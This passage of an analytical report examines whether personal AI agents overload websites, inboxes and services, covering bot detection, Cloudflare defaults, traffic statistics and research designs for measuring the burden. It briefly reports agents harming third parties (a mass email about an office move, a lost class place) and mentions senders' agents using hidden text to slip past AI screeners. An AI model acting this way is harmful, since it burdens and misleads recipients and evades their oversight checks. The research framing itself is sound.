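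Even a puzzle that stops every agent could waste more time than it saves. Suppose 10,000 people and 500 agents visit a small company's contact page each day, and every agent leaves a message that takes an employee two minutes to deal with. Without a puzzle, the employees lose nearly 17 hours a day. A ten-second puzzle would save those hours, but the 10,000 people would spend almost 28 hours solving it. The company may still choose it, because it doesn't bear the loss of its customers' time. People would lose much less time if the puzzle appeared only when they wanted to send a message.

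A stricter approach is to give each person a single credential, based on a passport or on an iris scan, as the company World does. This could make free allowances work, since one person could no longer pose as fifty people. But people can sell their credential or lend it to an agent, so although it shows that a person is responsible for an account, an agent may be the one using it.

Such a check shuts out people without documents or a suitable phone and deters those with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a tenant reporting a landlord. It also would not have stopped the agents that wrote to Sebo if each belonged to a different person with a valid credential.

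### Websites that block agents or charge them

Some of the largest changes in 2026 came from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) tried to identify who owned the internet addresses behind the million most popular domains. Cloudflare owned 40% of the addresses they could match to an owner, so its default settings affect a large part of the web.

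In July, Cloudflare (2026) began letting website owners set separate rules for search engines, for software that collects text to train AI, and for agents acting in real time for a person. Since September 15, it has by default blocked agents and training software from pages with adverts on new websites. The same default applies to existing websites with free accounts unless their owners opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

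This default protects advertising income, because an agent that reads a page doesn't look at the adverts, but it isn't a good way to protect people's time. It may block an agent that is comparing recipes or product reviews and creating no work for anyone, while leaving a contact form open to agents because the page has no adverts. It could also stop a blind person's agent from reading a page that is badly designed for screen readers. Owners can choose different settings, but many people never change a default.

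Cloudflare also wants websites to be able to charge bots. In February, Cloudflare (2026) released a template that bills bots and lets people in free. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts Publishers in Control With Default Block on AI Web Crawlers* reports that Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare's system for charging AI companies to collect sites' content, is becoming Pay Per Use, which bases payments on the content's value. A similar charge for enquiries would work like the deposit above, but without the refund, and would also depend on telling bots from people.

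A frequently repeated figure suggesting that websites do this badly is based on a misreading of a University of Bamberg study by Gundelach and colleagues. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study found 7% to 15% of traffic blocked because detection systems were "misfiring on real traffic". The researchers sent undisguised automated browsers from a data centre to the 10,000 most popular websites. Three of the browser set-ups were each blocked by about 7% of the sites, and the fourth, which ran without a visible window, was blocked by 15%. All of these visitors were bots, so most of the blocks were correct, and the study had no human visitors to compare them with.

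It did show how much detection depends on bots identifying themselves. The windowless browser gave its name as "HeadlessChrome". Gundelach and colleagues changed that name and revisited sites that had blocked only this browser. Of the 784 that responded, 590 no longer blocked it.

*Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 people browsing popular websites with two AI agents and several ordinary automated browsers on the same pages. Sites refused people 3.0% of the time on front pages and at most 0.4% of the time on inner pages. They refused the agents 3.5% of the time on front pages and never on inner pages. Browsers controlled by a standard automation tool were refused more often, on 3.9% to 7.2% of inner pages.

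The websites turned away few people and treated AI agents almost exactly the same way. The agents' cleverness doesn't explain this, because a free, modified version of the automation tool removed most of the extra refusals without any AI. The agents only read public pages, at most ten per site, and never logged in or sent a form, so the sites may be stricter about other activity. The human sample was also small, and some refusals may have had nothing to do with bots. Still, a website that relies on these checks to keep agents out is probably letting many of them in.

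### Recipients with agents of their own

Recipients can have their own AI judge whether a message is worth reading, regardless of who or what wrote it. A professor might tell the AI to forward questions from students and anything about a current project, and to discard requests for paid work. This could catch a polite, personal but irrelevant pitch that a spam filter would miss.

Whether screening messages from strangers is worthwhile depends on what the strangers usually want. Suppose someone gets 100 such messages a week, of which 10 are welcome, and spends ten seconds on each. An agent that removes 95% of the unwelcome messages and 5% of the welcome ones saves about 14 minutes a week and loses one welcome message every two weeks. That is about 28 minutes saved per lost message, worth $14 at $30 an hour, so the agent is worth using if losing a welcome message costs less than that. A journalist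 might accept those terms, but a plumber who could lose a $500 job should not, unless the agent puts doubtful messages in a folder that the plumber actually checks.

Senders will adapt to screening too. Their agents can learn which phrases get through, and hidden text in a message may get it past a poorly designed screener. A screener can also favour some senders by accident, as the employers' software did when it preferred applications written by certain AI models. Asking strangers to explain themselves may make busy people give up, but it won't stop agents, which will answer politely within seconds.

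Automated defences could also mistake a surge of genuine requests for an attack. An opinion piece, Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, imagines an outage in 2028 that sends many companies' agents to other cloud providers at once. Those providers' own agents treat the rush as an attack and lock out customers, which makes the crisis worse. Nothing similar has happened with household agents. But if a storm grounded 300 flights, thousands of genuine refund claims might arrive within minutes, and an airline's filter might block them as an attack.

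### How far the email precedent goes

Spam is a strong precedent for the optimists. At its peak, more than nine in ten emails were spam, yet email didn't collapse or become available only to people who could pay. It survived mainly because of filters, which didn't require ordinary users to prove anything.

But it took a long time. Spam peaked 18 years after Dwork and Naor's proposal, and Gmail didn't require bulk senders to authenticate their mail until 14 years after that. Muse reached millions of people in six weeks, so even if defences eventually catch up, there could be considerable disorder first.

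The pessimists are right that checks designed to spot machines, such as puzzles, browser checks and searches for identical copies, work poorly against agents that write and browse like people. The kind of detection in *FP-Agent* will probably help only until agents' makers learn to hide the traces it relies on. The pessimists' argument is weaker against defences that don't depend on spotting machines. A deposit costs an agent and a person the same, and a screening agent can reject an irrelevant pitch no matter who wrote it. AI has made such screening cheap enough for individuals, which it wasn't when spam peaked.

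The evidence for their other complaint, that defences make online life worse, is mixed. The phone system is a good example of the problem, since people now miss calls they would have wanted. Websites seem to turn away fewer people than the misreported figure suggests, but counting refusals leaves out the time people spend on puzzles and identity checks, as well as the people who gave up.

Email filters also had the advantage that hardly anyone wanted the spam. Much of what personal agents send will be reasonable requests from real customers and residents, which a company can't sensibly treat as junk. A parish council can get its email from Google, with one of the best filters in the world, but that filter will still deliver a polite, accurate letter about the broken bus shelter, and the clerk will have to answer it.

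## How to test the claim with data

On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots, meaning programs that visit websites by themselves, were making 57.4% of requests for webpages on the company's network. This figure covers every kind of bot, including the ones that have indexed pages for search engines for decades, and agents that run errands are a very small part of it. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) nevertheless reported it as the moment when AI agents overtook people. People who argue that agents are taking over the internet usually quote the share of web traffic that comes from bots.

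### What web traffic measures

The 57.4% figure covers only requests for webpages. When a person opens a news story, the browser fetches the page and then makes separate requests for its pictures, fonts and adverts, while many bots fetch only the text. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, found that bots made 34.8% of all requests in June, so people still made far more requests than bots. The two June figures are consistent if each page a person opens leads to about two and a half times as many requests as each page a bot opens.

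The security company Thales measures traffic to the websites and apps it protects, where attacks concentrate. Its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) attributes 53% of this traffic in 2025 to bots. Osmonbekov says bots overtook people in Thales' data in 2023, but the company's chart shows people at exactly 50% that year and 49% in 2024.

People were also probably a minority on Cloudflare's network before 2026. According to Cloudflare (2025), they made about 43% of webpage requests in January 2025 and 47% in early December. Prince's 42.6% is almost the same as the share 17 months earlier, though the company may have classified requests differently in the two sets of figures. AI bots averaged 4.2% of webpage requests over 2025, slightly less than Google's main crawler alone.

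HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from agents grew by 7,851% in 2025. That is nearly an 80-fold increase, but from a tiny base. A shop that had 5 visits from agents in 2024 and 400 in 2025 would report about the same growth. Even in December 2025, agents accounted for only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security saw. Over the year, 67.5% of that traffic came from crawlers collecting text to train models. Agents mostly looked at products, and 2.3% of their activity was on checkout pages, so roughly one in 2,500 AI-driven interactions involved an agent at a checkout.

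The true number of agents could be much higher than reported. HUMAN Security relies partly on bots to identify themselves, and Thales counts AI traffic only if it is labeled as AI or sets off a security rule. An agent that uses an ordinary browser may be mistaken for a person. False labels can also inflate the count. HUMAN Security found that many requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT and other AI services didn't come from those companies' computers.

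A change in how traffic is classified can also look like a change in behaviour. On September 24, bots' share of all requests on Cloudflare's network rose by about two percentage points, with increases the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare probably changed what it classifies as automated, since bots in different countries are unlikely to have all become more active at once.

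Even a perfect count of agents' visits would be a poor measure of chaos. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a shoe shopper who might look at four or five websites, while a chatbot given the same task might search up to 5,000. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), the engineer Sandi Besen says one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. Website owners pay for the extra computing, and Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) warns that even harmless bots can strain systems built for people. But no employee has to answer a page view, whereas people did have to deal with the 300 emails that a Dot sent about an office move, which would hardly register in these traffic figures.

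In November 2025 Prince expected bot traffic to overtake human traffic in the second half of 2027, and in March 2026 he moved the date to the first half of that year. By Cloudflare's count it happened in May 2026, more than a year ahead of his first forecast, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*. Prince now expects bots to make 1,000 times as many requests as people in about five years, but admits that all his earlier forecasts on this were wrong.

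For that to happen, the ratio of bot to human requests would have to almost quadruple every year. In HUMAN Security's data for 2025, automated traffic grew by 23.5% and human traffic by 3.1%, so the ratio rose by only a fifth. The forecast therefore assumes that AI traffic, which is growing much faster, will soon far exceed all other bot traffic. Even if the forecast is right, it won't show whether people's inboxes are fuller.

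### What to count instead

The table lists a proposed measure for each of the four kinds of chaos and one for the overall burden. The thresholds are also proposals, and someone who cares more about queues than email could reasonably set them differently. The baseline is 2025 because few members of the public had an agent then, although many already used chatbots.

| | Measure | Source | Baseline | Substantial change |
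|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted volume | Unwanted messages that get past a person's filters each week | Volunteers who sort their mail for one week every three months | Mail the same people kept from 2025 | 7 more a week |
| Delay | Typical wait for one type of case | Courts, benefit offices, records offices | 2025, and the trend since 2018 | 20% above the earlier trend for six months |
| Mistakes and side effects | Disputed purchases that the bank decides in the customer's favour, per 10,000 | Banks and card companies | 2025 | Up by a quarter |
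| Loss of trust | Share of genuine letters from strangers that get a reply | Test letters sent every three months | Email providers' records for 2025 | Down by a fifth |
| Overall burden | Hours a week spent on digital chores and on other people's agents | Time diaries | Diaries from 2025 | Half an hour, up or down |

Seven more unwanted messages a week would take up about six hours a year if each needed a minute's thought. There seems to be no published baseline for the number of unwanted messages people receive. Cloudflare found that more than 5% of the emails it analysed in 2025 were malicious, but that figure leaves out unwanted messages that aren't attacks, such as a polite pitch from an agent. Researchers could reconstruct part of a baseline by asking volunteers to sort a week of mail from 2025 and a recent week in the same way. However, people delete much of their junk, so the 2025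 count would be too low. It would be better to start a survey now, before many more people have agents.

An average could also hide a large increase for a few people. If one person in a hundred gets 100 more messages a week and everyone else gets the same number as before, the average rises by only one. So the survey should report separately on the people who receive the most messages.

Waiting times have the best baselines because many offices already publish them. Schmitz and colleagues also collected yearly figures from 2018 to 2025, where they existed, for services that may have seen a surge. But average waits are easy to misread. Suppose a court closes 100 ordinary cases a year, each after 14 months. If people also file 20 emergency applications that the court settles within a month, the overall average falls to under 12 months, even though ordinary cases still take 14. Researchers should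 therefore track each type of case separately and record how many staff are working on it.

Disputed purchases are a convenient measure of mistakes because banks log them and money is at stake. The total number of disputes would be misleading, since agents make it easier to file one. Counting only disputes the bank decides in the customer's favour removes many of the weak claims, though agents may also file good claims that people would once have let go. The closest published figures measure fraud rather than how often agents buy the wrong thing. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports HUMAN Security's finding that the share of payment traffic involving stolen card details was "low and stable" in 2025, while the volume that card issuers blocked rose by 20%.

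Bank records also don't show deleted leases or lost places on waiting lists. A survey could ask people whether an agent has caused them trouble in the past month. It would have to include people who don't use agents, because agents can harm them too, as happened to the person who lost a place in the Melbourne pilates class.

To measure trust, researchers could write to small firms, councils and academics with real questions and record how many answer. Detecting a drop in the reply rate from 50% to 40% would take about 400 letters in each round. The letters would take up recipients' time, so it would be wrong to send many more. Email providers could get a similar figure without bothering anyone, by calculating how often people reply to a first message from an individual.

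Hours spent on chores are the closest measure of the net burden, provided that time diaries include the time people spend supervising their own agents and dealing with other people's. Someone who saves an hour on refunds at home but spends an extra 40 minutes at work answering agents has gained only 20 minutes. A survey covering only chores at home would count the whole hour as a saving.

### Why a rise may have another cause

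Many of these measures were changing before agents arrived. In Thales' figures, people's share of traffic fell from 63% in 2019 to 53% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and then more slowly to 47% in 2025. Someone who looked only at the last three years could easily blame AI for all of that period's decline. Data on court cases and records requests call for the same caution, because new policies and staff cuts also affect waiting times.

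A second mistake is to confuse agents with people who use AI to write. These people account for almost all the surges in the flooding dataset. If an office counts every letter in a chatbot's style as the work of an agent, it will greatly overstate what agents do. Tang and Saadé recommend ways to trace an agent's actions across systems, including a record of what its user authorised it to do. Such a record would help to settle individual disputes and make the statistics more accurate.

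Changes in press attention can create an apparent trend by themselves. If agents cause 1,000 embarrassing accidents a month and newspapers report one in 100, there are ten stories. If editors become more interested and report one in 25, there are 40 stories about the same number of accidents. Later, when a deleted inbox is no longer news, the number of stories may fall while accidents increase.

Complaints come disproportionately from people with an audience, such as the journalists and academics who wrote about iLands. Surveying a random sample of adults would show whether the problem has spread to people who work in garages and nurseries. Some harms produce no complaints. A customer whose enquiry lands in a spam folder thinks the shop was rude, and a person who gives up on a phone queue leaves no record of why.

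### Comparing people with and without agents

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by comparing what happened with what would have happened without agents. Nobody can observe the second, but a similar group without agents can stand in for it.

Suppose two insurers each have 100,000 customers. One accepts complaints from agents through its website, and the other accepts them only by phone from the customers themselves. The table shows complaints per 1,000 customers in the year before agents spread and the year after.

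| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer open to agents | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Insurer closed to agents | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Difference | | | +3 |

Complaints rose from 10 to 16 per 1,000 at the open insurer and from 10 to 13 per 1,000 where agents couldn't complain. The estimated effect of agents is the difference between the two increases, (16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3 per 1,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Without the comparison, the insurer would have attributed all 6 additional complaints per 1,000 to agents.

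The estimate assumes that complaints at the two insurers would have risen by the same amount without agents. If the open insurer also raised its prices, and that alone would have pushed its complaints up by 5, agents caused only 1. The estimate also assumes that agents didn't affect complaints at the closed insurer. If a third of the increase there came from customers whose agents had told them they had a case, the effect at the open insurer is 4. Researchers can test the first assumption by checking whether complaints at the two insurers moved together in earlier years, but even if they did, they might not have continued to.

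Sample size also matters. With 100,000 customers at each insurer, chance alone could move the estimate by about 1.4 in either direction, so an effect of 3 would be fairly convincing. With 10,000 customers each, the margin is about 4.3, and the same result could easily be luck. A single parish council will never have enough letters to settle the question, but 300 councils together might. The result also wouldn't show whether the three extra complaints were justified, which would require looking at how the insurer decided them.

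Companies create comparisons like this whenever they launch a product in one country before another. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts petitions. Users in Australia got it eleven weeks later, in 2023. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* and compared the changes in the first three countries with the change in Australia. The trends had been parallel before the launch.

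With the tool, the typical petition became 54 words longer, an increase of 49%, and petitions became more alike. Participation on the site didn't change. The share of petitions that got at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People wrote about as many petitions even though writing had become easier, but each petition took perhaps 13 more seconds to read. An agent might have a larger effect, because it could also suggest causes and publish the petition itself.

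Corpus and colleagues compared everyone who had access to the tool, whether or not they used it. This avoids the common mistake of comparing AI-written petitions with other petitions. People who choose to use AI may be keener or less confident writers than those who don't, so that comparison would partly measure differences between the writers.

Muse offers a similar opportunity, because it reached the European Union 13 weeks after the United States. Researchers can still get records from that period, such as refund claims to airlines on both sides of the Atlantic. But fewer than 3% of people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent by late October. Even if they had all made twice as many claims as before, the total would have risen by less than 3%, and the extra claims caused by a single storm could hide a rise that small.

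Launches staggered by price can also help. OpenAI limited Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month until December 2, when it added those paying $20. It could compare changes in the $20 subscribers' behaviour after that date with changes in free users' behaviour. In Europe, though, Dots arrived only five days before Muse reached the EU, and both arrived in time for Christmas shopping and January returns. Researchers won't be able to use Europe-wide statistics to separate the effects of the two products from each other or from seasonal changes.

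Researchers can also compare services that admit agents with services that don't, as in the insurance example. For example, Cloudflare's default block on agents covers new websites but not older ones with paid accounts. A researcher could compare enquiries to similar paying sites created just before and just after the block took effect on September 15. But an agent that can't reach one florist will try another, so the open sites may get enquiries that would otherwise have gone to the closed ones. The comparison would then exaggerate how much agents increase the total number of enquiries.

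The most reliable design is to decide by lottery who gets an agent. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) describes a field experiment on an online job market in which some jobseekers got automated help with their writing. They were more likely to be hired and earned higher wages, and their employers were just as satisfied as those who hired jobseekers without the help. The experiment is a useful model because it also measured the effects on recipients, in this case employers, while most studies of AI assistance measure only the effects on users.

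However, a lottery among individuals has a serious weakness. If 100 people compete for ten jobs and agents help 50 of them, those 50 may get eight jobs instead of five. The experiment would then appear to show that agents raise a person's chances from 4% to 16%, but there are still only ten jobs, so giving everyone an agent would leave the average chance at 10%. The experiment would also show very little of the congestion that occurs when everyone has an agent.

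Researchers can test the claim by randomly assigning whole towns, rather than individuals, to receive agents. They might offer free agents to all adults in 50 towns and to nobody in another 50, then compare queues at the town halls, messages to local shops and the hours people spend on chores. This works well for services that mostly deal with local people but badly for email, since an agent in one town can write to a professor in another. It would also be expensive, and as free agents spread, it will become hard to find 50 towns without them.

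Any trial should last at least a year. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after AI made cover letters easier to write on Freelancer.com, but they caution that workers and employers may take longer to adapt. They also expect AI to raise the number of applications much more in markets where applying is less restricted. A three-month trial of agents could overstate the chaos if it caught the first surge before any office had adapted, or understate it if it ended before users had learned to delegate much.

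### What each side should expect

Both camps expect more agents and more traffic, so a rise in bot traffic wouldn't favor either one. Their predictions should differ on what happens to everyone else. The table lists the predictions that seem to follow from each position for the end of 2028, with an early check at the end of 2027.

| | Pessimists should expect | Optimists should expect |
|---|---|---|
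| Unwanted messages | At least 7 more a week, including for people without a public profile | Little change, because filters catch most of the increase |
| Waiting times | At least 20% longer at services open to agents, compared with similar closed ones | A rise for a year at most, then a return to the earlier trend |
| Mistakes | More harm to third parties, even per errand, as people delegate riskier tasks | Less harm per errand, and few serious cases that nobody can undo |
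| Replies to genuine letters | Down by a fifth | No lasting drop |
| Hours on chores | No saving once recipients' time is included | At least half an hour a week less for the average adult |

These predictions apply only if agents become common. If daily use stays at a few million people, quiet inboxes won't show that the predictions were wrong. A reasonable threshold would be at least one in five adults in a country using an agent every week.

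If that happens and unwanted messages and waiting times have barely moved by the end of 2028, the pessimists will have been wrong about ordinary life, even if journalists' inboxes are overwhelmed. They shouldn't then be able to defend their prediction by saying the increase is still coming. The optimists' claim that institutions adjust quickly should be held to the same standard. Email filters took many years to bring spam under control, so a bad 2027 is compatible with the optimists' view, but a service that is still 20% slower after two years of heavy use would count against it.

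Some results would be harder to interpret. Inboxes might stay quiet only because people have stopped accepting mail from strangers, and then the drop in replies should count as evidence for the pessimists. Or hours spent on chores might not change because people use the time they save to claim refunds they used to ignore. Something like this seems to have happened with ChatGPT, whose users spent about as long on chores as before. Unchanged hours would disappoint the optimists who promised free time, but they wouldn't show that life had become more chaotic.

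The average adult might also save half an hour a week while small offices get much slower. Both sides should therefore publish separate forecasts for users, other individuals and small organisations, with numbers and dates. A prediction that things will get "annoying" is hard to check, but Prince's forecasts had numbers and dates, so it was easy to see that they were wrong.

### Data that only the companies hold

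Outside researchers can run surveys and collect waiting times, but they can't find out how many errands agents complete, which they would need to calculate accident rates. Meta and OpenAI have this number for Muse and Dots. The companies could also count how many emails their agents send to people who have never written to the user, how often the recipients reply or ask for the emails to stop, and how often users undo something an agent did.

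Companies can already sort requests by purpose. Schmitz and colleagues cite an analysis that classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as help with government business. A company that runs AI agents could classify requests for refunds, bookings and job applications in the same way and publish monthly totals by country, without revealing anything about individual users.

Companies cannot tell from their logs whether a user would have run an errand without the agent, and the net burden depends heavily on that. They could find out by asking a small random sample of users right after an errand, or by delaying access for a random tenth of new users and comparing how many claims and enquiries the two groups make. Technology companies routinely run such tests to see whether a new feature keeps people using a product. Measuring the feature's effect on the people who receive the emails would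 take little extra work, but companies have less reason to do it.

Other companies have data from the recipients' side. Google and Microsoft can see how often people mark a first message from an agent's address as spam, and card companies can compare disputes over agents' purchases with disputes over purchases the same customers made themselves. Anyone with PawLogic's delivery records could determine within a day how widespread the iLands emails were.
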